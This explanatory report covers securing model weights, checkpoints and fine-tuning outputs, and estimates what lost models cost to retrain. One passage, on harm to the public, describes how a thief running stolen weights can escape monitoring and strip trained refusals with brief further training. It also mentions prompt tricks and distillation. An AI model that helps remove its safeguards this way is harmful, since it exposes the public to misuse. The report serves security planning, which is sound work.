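# Protecting model checkpoints and fine-tuning outputs: replacement cost, value and security priorities

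## What are checkpoints and fine-tuning outputs, and what does it mean to rank them?

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants is stored as large files of numbers, called weights or parameters. A training program adjusts the weights over weeks or months until the model predicts text well, and the final weights determine what the model can do. Because training takes so long, the program regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not wipe out all the work. After training, the developer or a customer may train the model a little further for a narrower purpose. This is called fine-tuning, and a fine-tuning output is also a file of numbers.

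Organisations that hold checkpoints and fine-tuning outputs have to decide how much effort to spend on protecting them, compared with the data and code used to make them. Many put the weights first. Whether this is right depends on what the files would cost to replace, what they are worth, and what goes wrong, since an intruder may copy, alter or destroy them.

### From raw text to a released model

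Apertus, a family of language models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, is a useful example because its developers publish nearly everything, including what went wrong. The larger version has 70 billion weights. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how the first release was developed, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) does the same for its successor.

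The team first collected text, mostly from existing archives, then filtered it and converted it into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The result filled about 63 terabytes (TB) in some 2,800 files. The code consisted of an adapted copy of Nvidia's training software, Megatron-LM, and launch scripts that set options such as the learning rate and when to save. Training the 70-billion-weight model took roughly three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). The program saved a checkpoint every 250 steps.

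Xu and colleagues built version 1.5 by loading the finished weights of the first version and continuing training on about 2 trillion more tokens, which now included images and audio. This produced a new base model, the model from which fine-tuning starts. They then applied supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify, and finally training on pairs of better and worse answers. The team published the weights of the base model and the weights from each later stage. All of them are about the same size because this kind of fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but not their number.

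Most organisations enter this chain near its end, by training somebody else's base model on their own examples. The base model is often open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights. Some organisations produce a full set of changed weights, as the Apertus team did. Others produce an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour and does not work without that model.

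A company can gather its weights on a few secured servers, but code and know-how spread widely. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, finds them on developers' hard drives, in documents and chat channels, and in people's heads. An earlier RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), notes that many researchers and engineers must know a model's architecture, the layout of its network, but few need to read the whole weights file, since most work with a model goes through an interface that takes a question and returns an answer. Some of the security experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

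Checkpoints fall somewhere in between. The training program saves them automatically, but the engineers who restart failed runs and the administrators who manage the disks can usually access them. The Apertus checkpoints were stored on a supercomputer that also served unrelated scientific projects.

### What the files contain and how large they are

If each weight takes 2 bytes, a file containing a model's 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes (GB). Anyone who wants to run the model needs this file, a description of the architecture and suitable hardware.

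Continuing its training takes more. Training moves each weight in very small steps, and a 2-byte number is too coarse to register many of them, so the program keeps a second copy of every weight at higher precision, in 4 bytes. The usual training algorithm, Adam, also keeps two running averages for each weight. One tracks the recent corrections that the training data called for, the other tracks the squares of those corrections, and Adam uses both to decide how far to move the weight next. Each average takes another 4 bytes. The high-precision copy and the averages together are the optimizer state, and a checkpoint that includes them is a full training checkpoint. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, a paper on saving checkpoints efficiently, give the sum:

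2 (weights) + 4 (high-precision copy) + 8 (two averages) = 14 bytes per weight

For 70 billion weights that makes 980 GB, seven times the size of the weights alone.

Other published figures differ, mostly because people count different things. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 840 GB, which includes the optimizer state but not the 2-byte weights. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, gives 912 GB, which is 980 billion bytes if a gigabyte means 2<sup>30</sup> bytes. Xu and colleagues report about 1.2 TB for Apertus. They used AdEMAMix, a variant of Adam that keeps one more running average, and an extra 4 bytes per weight for that average would bring the total to 1,260 GB. Without the optimizer state, their checkpoint is 132 GB, close to the expected 140 GB after allowing for the choice of unit.

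A full training checkpoint also holds items that hardly add to its size, such as the state of the random-number generator, which the storage-industry association SNIA (2026) lists among a checkpoint's contents.

The weights alone are enough to run a model, but resuming training without the optimizer state can cause large spikes or noisy updates, according to *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on slimmer checkpoints. The Apertus team's practice suggests that how much the state matters depends on when training resumes. They began version 1.5 with an empty optimizer state and emptied it again each time they lengthened the text the model could take in. But when they changed the number of machines in the middle of a run, they converted the state by hand because a reset would have disturbed training. So a new stage can start from weights alone, while a run that stops halfway needs the full checkpoint.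 To save space, the team kept the optimizer state at the boundaries between phases and deleted it from the checkpoints in between.

The optimizer state contains the high-precision copy of the weights, so anyone who copies the optimizer files has the model, even without the file labeled "weights". Securing the 140 GB weights file therefore protects very little if the 840 GB of optimizer files stay on ordinary storage.

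A full checkpoint is also usually split across several files, because each process in the training job saves its own piece. In the MLCommons benchmark for a model of this size, 64 processes write about 14 GB each. A thief has to collect all the pieces to get the complete model, and if one is lost, the owner may be unable to load the rest.

Checkpoints are also numerous. MLCommons takes its failure rates from Meta, whose Llama 3 training run on 16,000 processors had 419 failures in 54 days. A common rule of thumb is to save about 20 checkpoints between expected failures, which for a cluster of that size would mean one every 9.3 minutes. Most of these copies are kept only briefly, but several may exist at any moment, some on remote disks and some, in designs like that of Han and colleagues, in the memory of neighbouring machines.

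An adapter is much smaller than its base model. For a base model with 70 billion weights, an ordinary adapter might add 200 million. At 2 bytes per weight, that takes 400 megabytes, or about 0.3 per cent of the base model's size. The file fits on a USB stick and is easy to share through a link in an e-mail.

| File | Size for a model of 70 billion weights | Who usually has access |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared training data | 63 TB for the first Apertus | Data team; the raw text is often public |
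| Training code and settings | Small text files | Most researchers and engineers |
| Full training checkpoint | About 980 GB | Training team, storage administrators |
| Weights alone, base or fully fine-tuned | 140 GB | Some researchers, and the servers that run the model |
| Adapter | About 0.4 GB in the example above | The team or customer that trained it |

### Copied, altered or gone

Security specialists classify harm to information by whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means secrecy. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) defines it as "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure". Integrity means freedom from tampering, and availability means the owner has access when needed. These three failures look very different for a weights file.

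When confidentiality fails, a thief has a copy. The owner's file is still in place and works as before, so the owner may not notice for a long time. The owner also has no way to take the copy back.

When integrity fails, the owner still has a file with the right name and size, but its contents are no longer what training produced. Nobody can spot this by reading 70 billion numbers. In a harmless accident at Apertus, the tool that converted checkpoints for testing silently dropped a setting that controls how the model handles word positions. The converted models scored worse than the originals, so part of the model's apparent decline came from the conversion. This error showed up in the test scores, but someone who alters a model on purpose can try to keep the scores unchanged.

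One partial remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they hand to others. A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since the hash was computed. If the tampering happened earlier, during training or in the data, the hash will match even though the model is corrupted. The owner then has to go back to the last good checkpoint, the most recent surviving one known to be uncorrupted.

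When availability fails, the owner has lost the file or cannot access it. The cause may be an attacker, a broken disk or routine file cleanup. During the work on version 1.5, a storage system that automatically deletes old files deleted some of the prepared training data. The team recovered because it could regenerate every dataset from its preparation script.

Integrity and availability overlap somewhat. The American standard counts the unauthorized destruction of information as a loss of integrity, according to Clayton State University's summary. But people who plan backups tend to treat a deleted file as an availability problem, because they need another copy.

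An argument for protecting weights may apply to only some of these losses. RAND's 2024 study, probably the best-known argument for guarding weights, covers only theft, copying and mimicry. RAND acknowledges that integrity and availability are important but sets them aside. Its case for concentrating on weights therefore does not establish how high they should rank when the danger is sabotage or a failed disk.

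### Regeneration cost and economic value

Calling a model valuable can refer to its regeneration cost or its economic value, which are quite different. Regeneration cost is the money and time needed to produce an equivalent file again, given what has survived. Economic value is what holding the file, or being its only holder, is worth in future income or avoided cost.

The words "given what has survived" matter in the first definition because the same model can have very different regeneration costs depending on what was backed up. Suppose the Apertus team lost its 70-billion-weight base model of version 1.5. If the team still had the first version, it would mainly have to repeat the continued training, which took about 1.5 million GPU-hours. If it had lost the first version too, it would also have to repeat the 6 million GPU-hours of training that produced it. If a crash destroyed only the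 work since the last checkpoint, the team would have to repeat at most 250 steps.

Economic value has two parts, which an owner can lose separately. One comes from using the model, either to sell its answers or to do the owner's own work. The other comes from exclusivity, because customers who want this model's abilities have to go to the owner.

Theft ends the owner's exclusive access to a model but leaves the owner's copy intact, so the price of a training run does not measure the loss. The loss may be smaller than that price, if the thief cannot compete or a better model is about to appear, or much larger. Deletion of the only copy may cost the owner a full training run and months of income, but rivals gain only from the owner's delay. The loss from tampering includes restoring the last good checkpoint, repeating the work done since, and any harm the altered model did while people relied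 on it.

An asset can therefore rank high for one kind of loss and low for another. The published Apertus weights are an extreme case. Stealing them is meaningless because anyone may download them, and RAND observes that securing particular copies of a public model no longer has any value. Deleting them from the team's own servers would be a nuisance, since other copies exist all over the world. But altering the official file would affect everyone who downloads it afterwards. For a company's secret model with good backups, theft is the main worry and deletion a minor one. The preparation scripts that rescued the Apertus data are small and public, so a thief would have little interest in them, but losing them at the wrong moment would have badly hurt the project.

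### Sorting assets by the harm their loss would do

Organisations turn these judgements into a plan through asset classification. They list their assets, estimate how much harm each kind of loss would cause for each one, and protect each in proportion to that harm. NIST (2004), in a bulletin on its standard, calls the resulting classification the starting point for choosing security controls.

Compiling the list is not trivial, as Apertus shows. When the team first trained the smaller model of version 1.5, the data was scattered across personal directories with no single manifest. The launch scripts left out the high-quality English web text, the mathematics and the program code. The model's command of text deteriorated, even though no attacker was involved and no file was missing. The learning rate was also wrong, and the team discarded the run and started again.

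ETSI's standard asks for an inventory that also records how assets depend on one another, which is essential for models. An adapter is useless without the exact base model it was trained on, and a full training checkpoint is of little use without software that can read it. As the deletion at Apertus showed, prepared data can be replaced as long as the scripts and sources still exist. An inventory that doesn't link these assets will understate the importance of the small files that large ones depend on.

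The American standard estimates harm by grading each of the three losses separately as low, moderate or high, so one asset carries three grades. Protection then follows the grades and need not be uniform. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who use five security levels, mention an organisation that keeps its weights at level four and its algorithmic insights (the techniques and design know-how behind its models) at level two, because it thinks adversaries are more likely to target the weights. They add that stolen weights can reveal some of those techniques, so the level chosen for one asset affects the other.

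ETSI counts anyone who creates or adapts a model as a developer, so a firm that only fine-tunes has to go through the same exercise. For example, an insurer might train an adapter for an open-weight model on its own claims files. The base model's 140 GB of weights are the largest file on the insurer's disk, but their theft would matter least. The base model gets a low grade for confidentiality and availability, since the insurer can download it again, and a high grade for integrity. The claims files get a high grade for confidentiality, regardless of the model's value. The adapter falls somewhere between, and its grade for availability depends on whether the insurer still has the claims files and the training settings.

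## Why do many security planners put trained weights first?

Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, tend to put the weights first. Much of the published reasoning for this traces back to RAND's 2024 study of weight theft. RAND argues for concentrating on weights because a thief gains a great deal by copying them and the owner has a realistic chance of preventing the theft. The order can differ for an insurer that ranks assets by the harm their loss would do, since its claims files can come ahead of a 140 GB model.

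### RAND's two reasons

The first reason is that stealing a frontier model's weights lets a rival avoid training, which requires computing power, data and algorithmic work that are all hard to obtain. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which it may be possible to infer from their structure, and computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

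The second reason is that weights are easier to protect than architectures or training data. An engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and copying 2 TB over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours, which gives the owner time to notice. Since few people need to read the whole file, the owner can keep it on a few monitored servers and give hardly anyone direct access.

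In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the study, explains why direct access matters so much. Suppose 50 employees can read the whole file, and the chief executive is 98 per cent sure that any given one of them would not steal it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody steals it is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36 per cent. With 20 employees it is 67 per cent, and with 10 it is 82 per cent. On these assumptions, a sizeable risk would remain even if access were cut to the low tens, as some of RAND's experts wanted, so it matters a good deal whether those people can copy the file or only query it.

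### What the evidence covers

RAND drew on published literature and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were government security specialists, security industry professionals, independent AI experts and insider-threat specialists. RAND warns that not all of them supported every conclusion. They largely agreed on basic protection but disagreed more about how to stop the strongest attackers. For example, some thought limiting how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights would be very useful, while others thought it would fail and interfere with legitimate work.

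The experts estimated how feasible 38 ways of stealing weights would be for attackers of different strengths, and advised on defences. Their estimates do not compare weights with data or code, so only RAND's two reasons support the decision to focus on weights.

The study also covers only the theft of frontier models whose weights are not public. Its list of attacks omits data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, because this seldom helps a thief. A planner worried about sabotage would want data poisoning near the top of the list.

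### Worth most, or most convenient to steal?

RAND's first reason shows that stolen weights save a thief a lot of work, but not that they are worth more than the data and code behind them. A thief who steals the weights gets the results of training but cannot recover the full dataset or the training code from them, and would need both to build a successor.

The most valuable asset to steal depends on what the thief lacks. A criminal group without a data centre wants a model that already works. A rival company with plenty of processors and engineers may gain more from a training technique, which it can apply to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some techniques more valuable in some respects than any single model.

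Nevo said the team had decided to "at least start" with weights, and that code, algorithmic insights and training data also need protection. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also recommends protecting every stage from data to finished model, but names the weights after post-training as the "likely most immediate target". Planners should take this prediction about attackers into account, but the most likely target may not be the most valuable one.

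*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on expert interviews and a workshop, calls weights "arguably the most valuable and hardest-to-replace component" of frontier AI systems. But a thief who copies the weights leaves the owner's files in place, so the difficulty of replacing them is a better reason for backups than for secrecy.

Their figures also vary, from hundreds of millions of dollars for training a frontier model to billions for research and development. The larger figure presumably includes research that will also serve later models, and the owner keeps that research when a thief copies one model's weights. The agenda does not independently confirm RAND's argument, because Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both.

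The assumption that a stolen model costs little to run has become weaker since 2024, because many newer models do much more computation before they answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers a case where training compute stops growing while the compute used to run a model rises a hundredfold. A thief serving many customers would still have to pay the running costs, so free weights would save only a small part of the total. On RAND's figures, a hundredfold rise would make running costs match the $78 million training bill after about 156 billion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion.

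An earlier version of Ord's paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), adds that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model had been falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a saving of $78 million would shrink to less than $5 million in two years. Ord concludes that the value of securing weights would fall "somewhat", and only if computing power goes mainly into running models.

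### A reason for rank or for where to spend first?

How easy an asset is to guard affects how much protection a given budget buys, but not how much harm the asset's theft would do. Suppose a developer would lose $100 million from the theft of its weights and $150 million from the theft of its training techniques. Spending $1 million on the weights lowers the chance of theft by 20 percentage points, which avoids an expected loss of $20 million. Spending the same amount on the techniques lowers the chance by 5 points and avoids $7.5 million. The weights should get the first million, even though losing the techniques would be worse. Once the developer has taken the cheap measures, another million might lower the risk to the weights by only 3 points, so the techniques should come next.

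Gekker and colleagues ranked possible security projects separately by importance and cost-effectiveness. Fourteen workshop participants scored the projects for importance, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. The researchers then calculated cost-effectiveness from importance, effort and how much others were already doing. Two of the projects would directly protect weights in use. Confidential computing, which runs a model in a shielded part of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read, ranked fourth for importance. A tamper-resistant hardware module that stores the weights and runs the model ranked eighth. Neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness, where a shared library of security tools and guidance ranked first.

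These are a small group's judgements about projects, and they do not rank weights against other assets. Three of the authors also work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. Their disclosed conflict of interest mainly concerns the recommendations on testing, auditing and standards, and less the hardware module.

Weights can also be harder to guard once a model is widely used. RAND's plan relies on keeping them in few places, but a popular model has to run wherever there is capacity to serve its users. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in use, describes companies running models on rented processors, in shared data centres and across distant regions. The same weights may stay in service through millions of requests, which gives an attacker a stable target. Training clusters tend to be more uniform and more tightly controlled than the systems that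 serve users.

Google DeepMind observes that many people inside the company end up with access to a model's weights because so many teams work on collecting data and training it. RAND warns that one poorly protected copy can undo good security everywhere else. A developer therefore has to make its weights easy to guard by removing spare copies and replacing direct access with narrow interfaces. Even then, RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach the highest of its five security levels, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Securing the weights also doesn't stop distillation, in which an outsider trains another model on the protected model's answers.

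Smaller files lack the protection that size provides. Over the same 100-megabit connection, the 140 GB weights of a 70-billion-weight model take about three hours to copy, while a 0.4 GB adapter takes 32 seconds. An organisation that only fine-tunes cannot count on an unusually large transfer to detect theft.

### Harm to the public

Some of the harm from stolen weights falls on people unconnected to the owner. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts, and it also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A thief who runs a private copy escapes the monitoring and can remove the trained refusals. According to Gekker and colleagues, this takes further training on relatively few examples, and the model keeps its abilities. The thief can then distribute a permanently unrestricted version, whereas someone who tricks a hosted model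 with a clever prompt gets unsafe answers only for a while.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that thieves would also not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to deploy models safely. It reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so this part of the argument rests on what thieves could do with stolen models.

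The public-safety reason can apply even to a model that was cheap to train, since stealing it would be dangerous if the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a newer, better model could reduce the competitive value of stolen weights, but that his main worry was terrible misuse, which would remain possible.

Stolen weights are ready to use, whereas someone who steals training code still has to find data and computing power and complete a training run before they have a dangerous model. This is a stronger argument for putting weights ahead of data and code than the cost of the inputs.

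The danger a theft adds also depends on which models anyone can already download. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If open models soon acquire the same dangerous ability, the theft brings the danger forward by some months, which could still matter a great deal. But the estimate comes from general benchmarks, and open models may lag further behind in dangerous skills, especially if their developers removed hazardous material from the training data.

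Higher running costs do not necessarily reduce this danger. Ord notes that someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon may need good performance on only a few tasks. Such a person could afford a lot of computation for each answer, and enough computation would make more models capable of helping. The public risk from stolen weights could therefore grow even as their commercial value falls.

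A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing this kind of harm. RAND makes the related argument that policymakers need to be able to discuss security plans with AI companies, because one security team's view of the threat can affect people far beyond the company. The public-safety reason for protecting weights mostly doesn't apply to a firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model, since anyone can already strip the safeguards from the public copy. It does apply if the firm's own training has added a dangerous ability.

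## What does it cost to train a lost model or checkpoint again?

The regeneration cost of a lost model includes the income that the owner misses while training a replacement, but not the price of anything that survived. The estimate has five terms:

regeneration cost = computing + data + staff + testing + income lost to delay

### Estimating each term

Computing is the number of processors times the hours they run times the hourly price. A run on 10,000 accelerators (graphics processors or similar chips) that lasts 90 days at $2.50 an hour costs:

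10,000 × 90 × 24 × $2.50 = $54 million

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume an hourly price of $1.50 to $3.00 per processor, so the same run could cost from $32 million to $65 million. An owner with its own data centre pays no rent, but its processors can do no other work for 90 days. The rental price is a reasonable estimate of that work's value.

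Developers sometimes publish the number of arithmetic operations in a run instead of the hours. Denain and Wu convert operations into money as follows:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per hour

They assume that most training achieves 15 to 35 per cent of a processor's peak speed, a share called utilization, and that reinforcement learning achieves less because the model has to generate answers as it trains. At 25 per cent utilization on Nvidia's H800 processor, which peaks at 989 trillion operations a second, the $54 million run amounts to about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

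These formulas do not count time lost to breakdowns, which can more than double the bill on a very large cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) estimates that a cluster of that size fails every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to restart. It therefore trains only 44 per cent of the time, and a run that needs 90 days of actual training would occupy it for about 205 days. The paper's redesigned system lets the healthy parts of the cluster continue while the rest recovers, which raises the share to 80 per cent and shortens the run to about 113 days. On about 32,000 processors the loss was only 3 to 5 per cent, so it can be left out of the example with 10,000.

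Retraining adds no data cost if the prepared copy of the data survives. If only the sources and scripts survive, preparing the data again takes some processing time. Some data is harder to replace because it came from the lost model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta fine-tuned its Llama 3 models in six rounds, with people comparing answers from the latest versions in each round. One training stage relied mainly on the newest comparisons because they best matched the model's current behaviour. A retrained base model will answer somewhat differently, so the old comparisons will fit it less well and the owner may have to pay for new ones.

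Staff costs are hard to find. Epoch AI broke down spending at Anthropic and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, but could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. If retraining took 100 people 90 days, at $500,000 a year each, their pay would come to about $12 million. The company would pay most of them anyway, so the real loss is the delay to their work on its next model.

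The owner must also repeat its capability and safety tests, because results for the old model do not carry over to a new one that differs in detail.

Lost income during retraining can easily exceed the cost of computing. If the missing model would have earned $1 million a day, 90 days of retraining add $90 million to the $54 million computing bill, and two weeks of testing add another $14 million. If the company can sell an older model in the meantime and keep four-fifths of the income, the loss over the 90 days falls to $18 million. Using twice as many accelerators for half as long would cost the same $54 million and, at the full $1 million a day, save $45 million in lost income, provided the owner can get the accelerators and training speeds up in proportion.

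### Experiments before the final run

DeepSeek reported in 2024 that training its DeepSeek-V3 model had cost $5.6 million. The figure excluded earlier research and experiments, which usually take up most of a developer's research computing. This work includes testing ideas on small models, generating artificial training data and training models that the developer never releases. Epoch AI's estimates of the cost of OpenAI's final training runs also exclude "derisking runs", the experiments that prepare for a big run.

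Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on final training runs with their total spending on research computing. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the total from documents the companies published when they went public. They estimated the cost of the final runs by applying the formula above to the number of operations, and allowed for the delay between training a model and releasing it.

| Company and period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Other research computing per $1 of final runs |
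|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

These shares are rough estimates. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs went into one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent. The true share is probably higher, because Denain and Wu could not remove the research on Hailuo from the total.

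These ratios also overstate the cost of replacing one model. Some of the research money went into ideas that failed or that will only help later models. An owner that still has its notes does not have to rediscover which ideas failed.

Total budgets have kept growing. Epoch AI, using press reports, estimates Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

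Single runs are much smaller than these budgets. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. This count includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there points out that the largest Claude models may still have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models.

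A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost between $120 million and $560 million on H800 processors, under Denain and Wu's assumptions. Newer processors should lower this cost, while long reinforcement learning would raise it.

### Three bills for the same model

The cost of replacing the $54 million model depends on who has to replace it. An owner that lost only the weights can start the final training run again immediately. An owner that also lost the recipe has to work out the settings first. An outsider has only public information to work from.

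A recipe includes the changes made during a run as well as the script that launched it. While training the largest Llama 3 model, Meta twice doubled the amount of text processed per step. It raised the share of non-English text and mathematics, added recent web pages and cut back on data that had turned out to be poor. Near the end, it increased the length of text the model could take in over six stages, then averaged several checkpoints to get the final weights. Someone repeating the run needs a record of all these decisions. With a good record, the second attempt could go better, because the team could leave out the poor data from the beginning.

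The table gives the cost of each of the three cases in millions of dollars, assuming that both owners still have their data, that testing costs $5 million and takes two weeks, and that 100 people work on the replacement until it is ready. The owner without a recipe spends as much on experiments as on the final run, and the experiments take 60 days. This is a guess, based on the assumption that its engineers remember most of what worked. The outsider's experiments cost 3.4 to 9.4 times as much as the final run, as in Denain and Wu's figures, and its staff need a year.

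| | Owner lost only the weights | Owner also lost the recipe | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Experiments | 0 | 54 | 184–508 |
| Data | 0 | 0 | Not priced |
| Staff | 14 | 22 | 50 |
| Testing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Income lost to delay | 104 | 164 | 0 |
| Total | 177 | 299 | 293–617, plus data |

In this example, a surviving recipe saves the owner $122 million, even though it may consist of a few small text files and a logbook. About half of the saving comes from avoiding 60 more days without income. The result depends heavily on the guess about experiments. If the key engineers have left, the owner's position is closer to the outsider's, except that the owner also loses income every day.

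The outsider loses no income because it has no product to interrupt. Its cost is roughly what a thief could save by copying the finished weights, so theft can be attractive even if the final training run was cheap.

But the outsider may not need to repeat all those experiments. Denain and Wu mention that a company behind the frontier can learn from those ahead of it by reading publications, picking up rumours, training on the leading models' answers or studying their behaviour for signs of how they were built. Just knowing that something is possible helps it decide where to look.

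If such shortcuts work, followers should spend a larger share of their computing on final runs. MiniMax does, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Epoch AI also reports that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying ideas has not eliminated the cost of experiments. The lower end of the outsider's range therefore seems more realistic than the upper end, but an estimate of $54 million would be far too low.

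### Old models become cheaper to match

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing, so the cost of replacing a model falls as it ages. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how quickly. They first combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and then related the score to the computing used in training:

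capability = k × log(operations) + b

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, b can be calculated for other models. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. For capability to stay constant as b rises, the natural logarithm of the number of operations has to fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, a year. The number of operations therefore falls by a factor of e<sup>1.77</sup>, or about 6, each year.

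At that rate, a year after the $54 million model was finished, an equally capable one would cost $9 million in computing. Training would take 15 days on the same cluster instead of 90, reducing lost income from $90 million to $15 million, a larger saving than the one on computing.

The factor of 6 is very uncertain. It ranges from 1 (no improvement) to 50, depending on which Llama generation k is taken from, so the computing bill after a year could be anywhere between $1 million and the original $54 million. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that progress is equally fast for small and large runs, because they didn't have enough data to check.

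Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress more directly, but only on very small models. They took a public dataset and a published model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. Over the six years, better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two effects multiply, the total is a factor of about 44, or slightly less than 2 a year.

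This is much slower than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. But Patel and Han looked only at pretraining, the first long stage on general text, and not at the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that come later. Their largest runs also used about one two-millionth as many operations as the $54 million run, and some methods may help only at larger scale.

Three well-known estimates agree that the computing needed halves every six to eight months, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay, raises the more basic objection that they measure different things. It calls the two estimates about training misleading and accepts the third, which is about the cost of running models.

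The leading companies' experience suggests the improvement is large. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms. A planner could reasonably assume a factor of 2 to 6, which would put the computing bill for the example at $9 million to $27 million after one year.

Only organisations with the newer methods and data get these savings. An owner that repeats the original training run will perform the same number of operations and pay nearly as much as the first time, so an owner that loses a year-old model would usually do better to train a new one with current methods. Rebuilding the old model makes sense mainly when customers or researchers depend on that version.

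### Losing part of a run

Frequent checkpoints limit the work that a crash destroys, but training may have to pause for each save.

Suppose that each save stops training for a time S, that the program saves at intervals of T, and that the cluster fails once every M on average. Saving then takes up a fraction S/T of the time. A failure strikes, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 of work, so failures waste a fraction T/(2M). The total waste is:

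S/T + T/(2M)

Longer intervals reduce the first part and increase the second. The sum is smallest where its slope, −S/T<sup>2</sup> + 1/(2M), equals zero. Solving for T gives:

T = √(2 × S × M)

At this interval, saving checkpoints and repeating lost work waste equal amounts of time. Engineers call it the Young-Daly interval. *SPARe* (2026), a study of training on very large clusters, credits the formula to papers from 1974 and 2006. The developers of Ling-1T, a model with a trillion weights, derived the same result in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) and saved every 48 minutes. That would be the best interval for a cluster that fails once a day and takes 48 seconds to save a checkpoint.

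Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 run used up to 16,384 processors. The run had 419 failures in 54 days, an average of one every 186 minutes. If a save takes one minute, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. The rule of thumb of 20 checkpoints between failures would be ideal only if a save took about 14 seconds.

With checkpoints 19 minutes apart, an average failure destroys nine and a half minutes of work, which costs about $6,500 at $2.50 per processor-hour. Over the 54 days, the 419 failures would waste $2.7 million and saving the checkpoints would cost another $2.7 million, out of a total of $53 million.

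Lablup, a South Korean company that manages computing clusters, applied the formula to a training run on a cluster of 504 processors. The cluster failed every 56 hours on average, and saving a checkpoint took 18 to 32 seconds. The formula gave a best interval of 45 to 60 minutes, but the team saved every 82 to 199 minutes, depending on the stage of training. Even so, the 23 abnormal stops each lost less than an hour of work on average. At $2.50 per processor-hour, the total loss was about $27,000, so choosing the wrong interval matters little for a cluster of this size.

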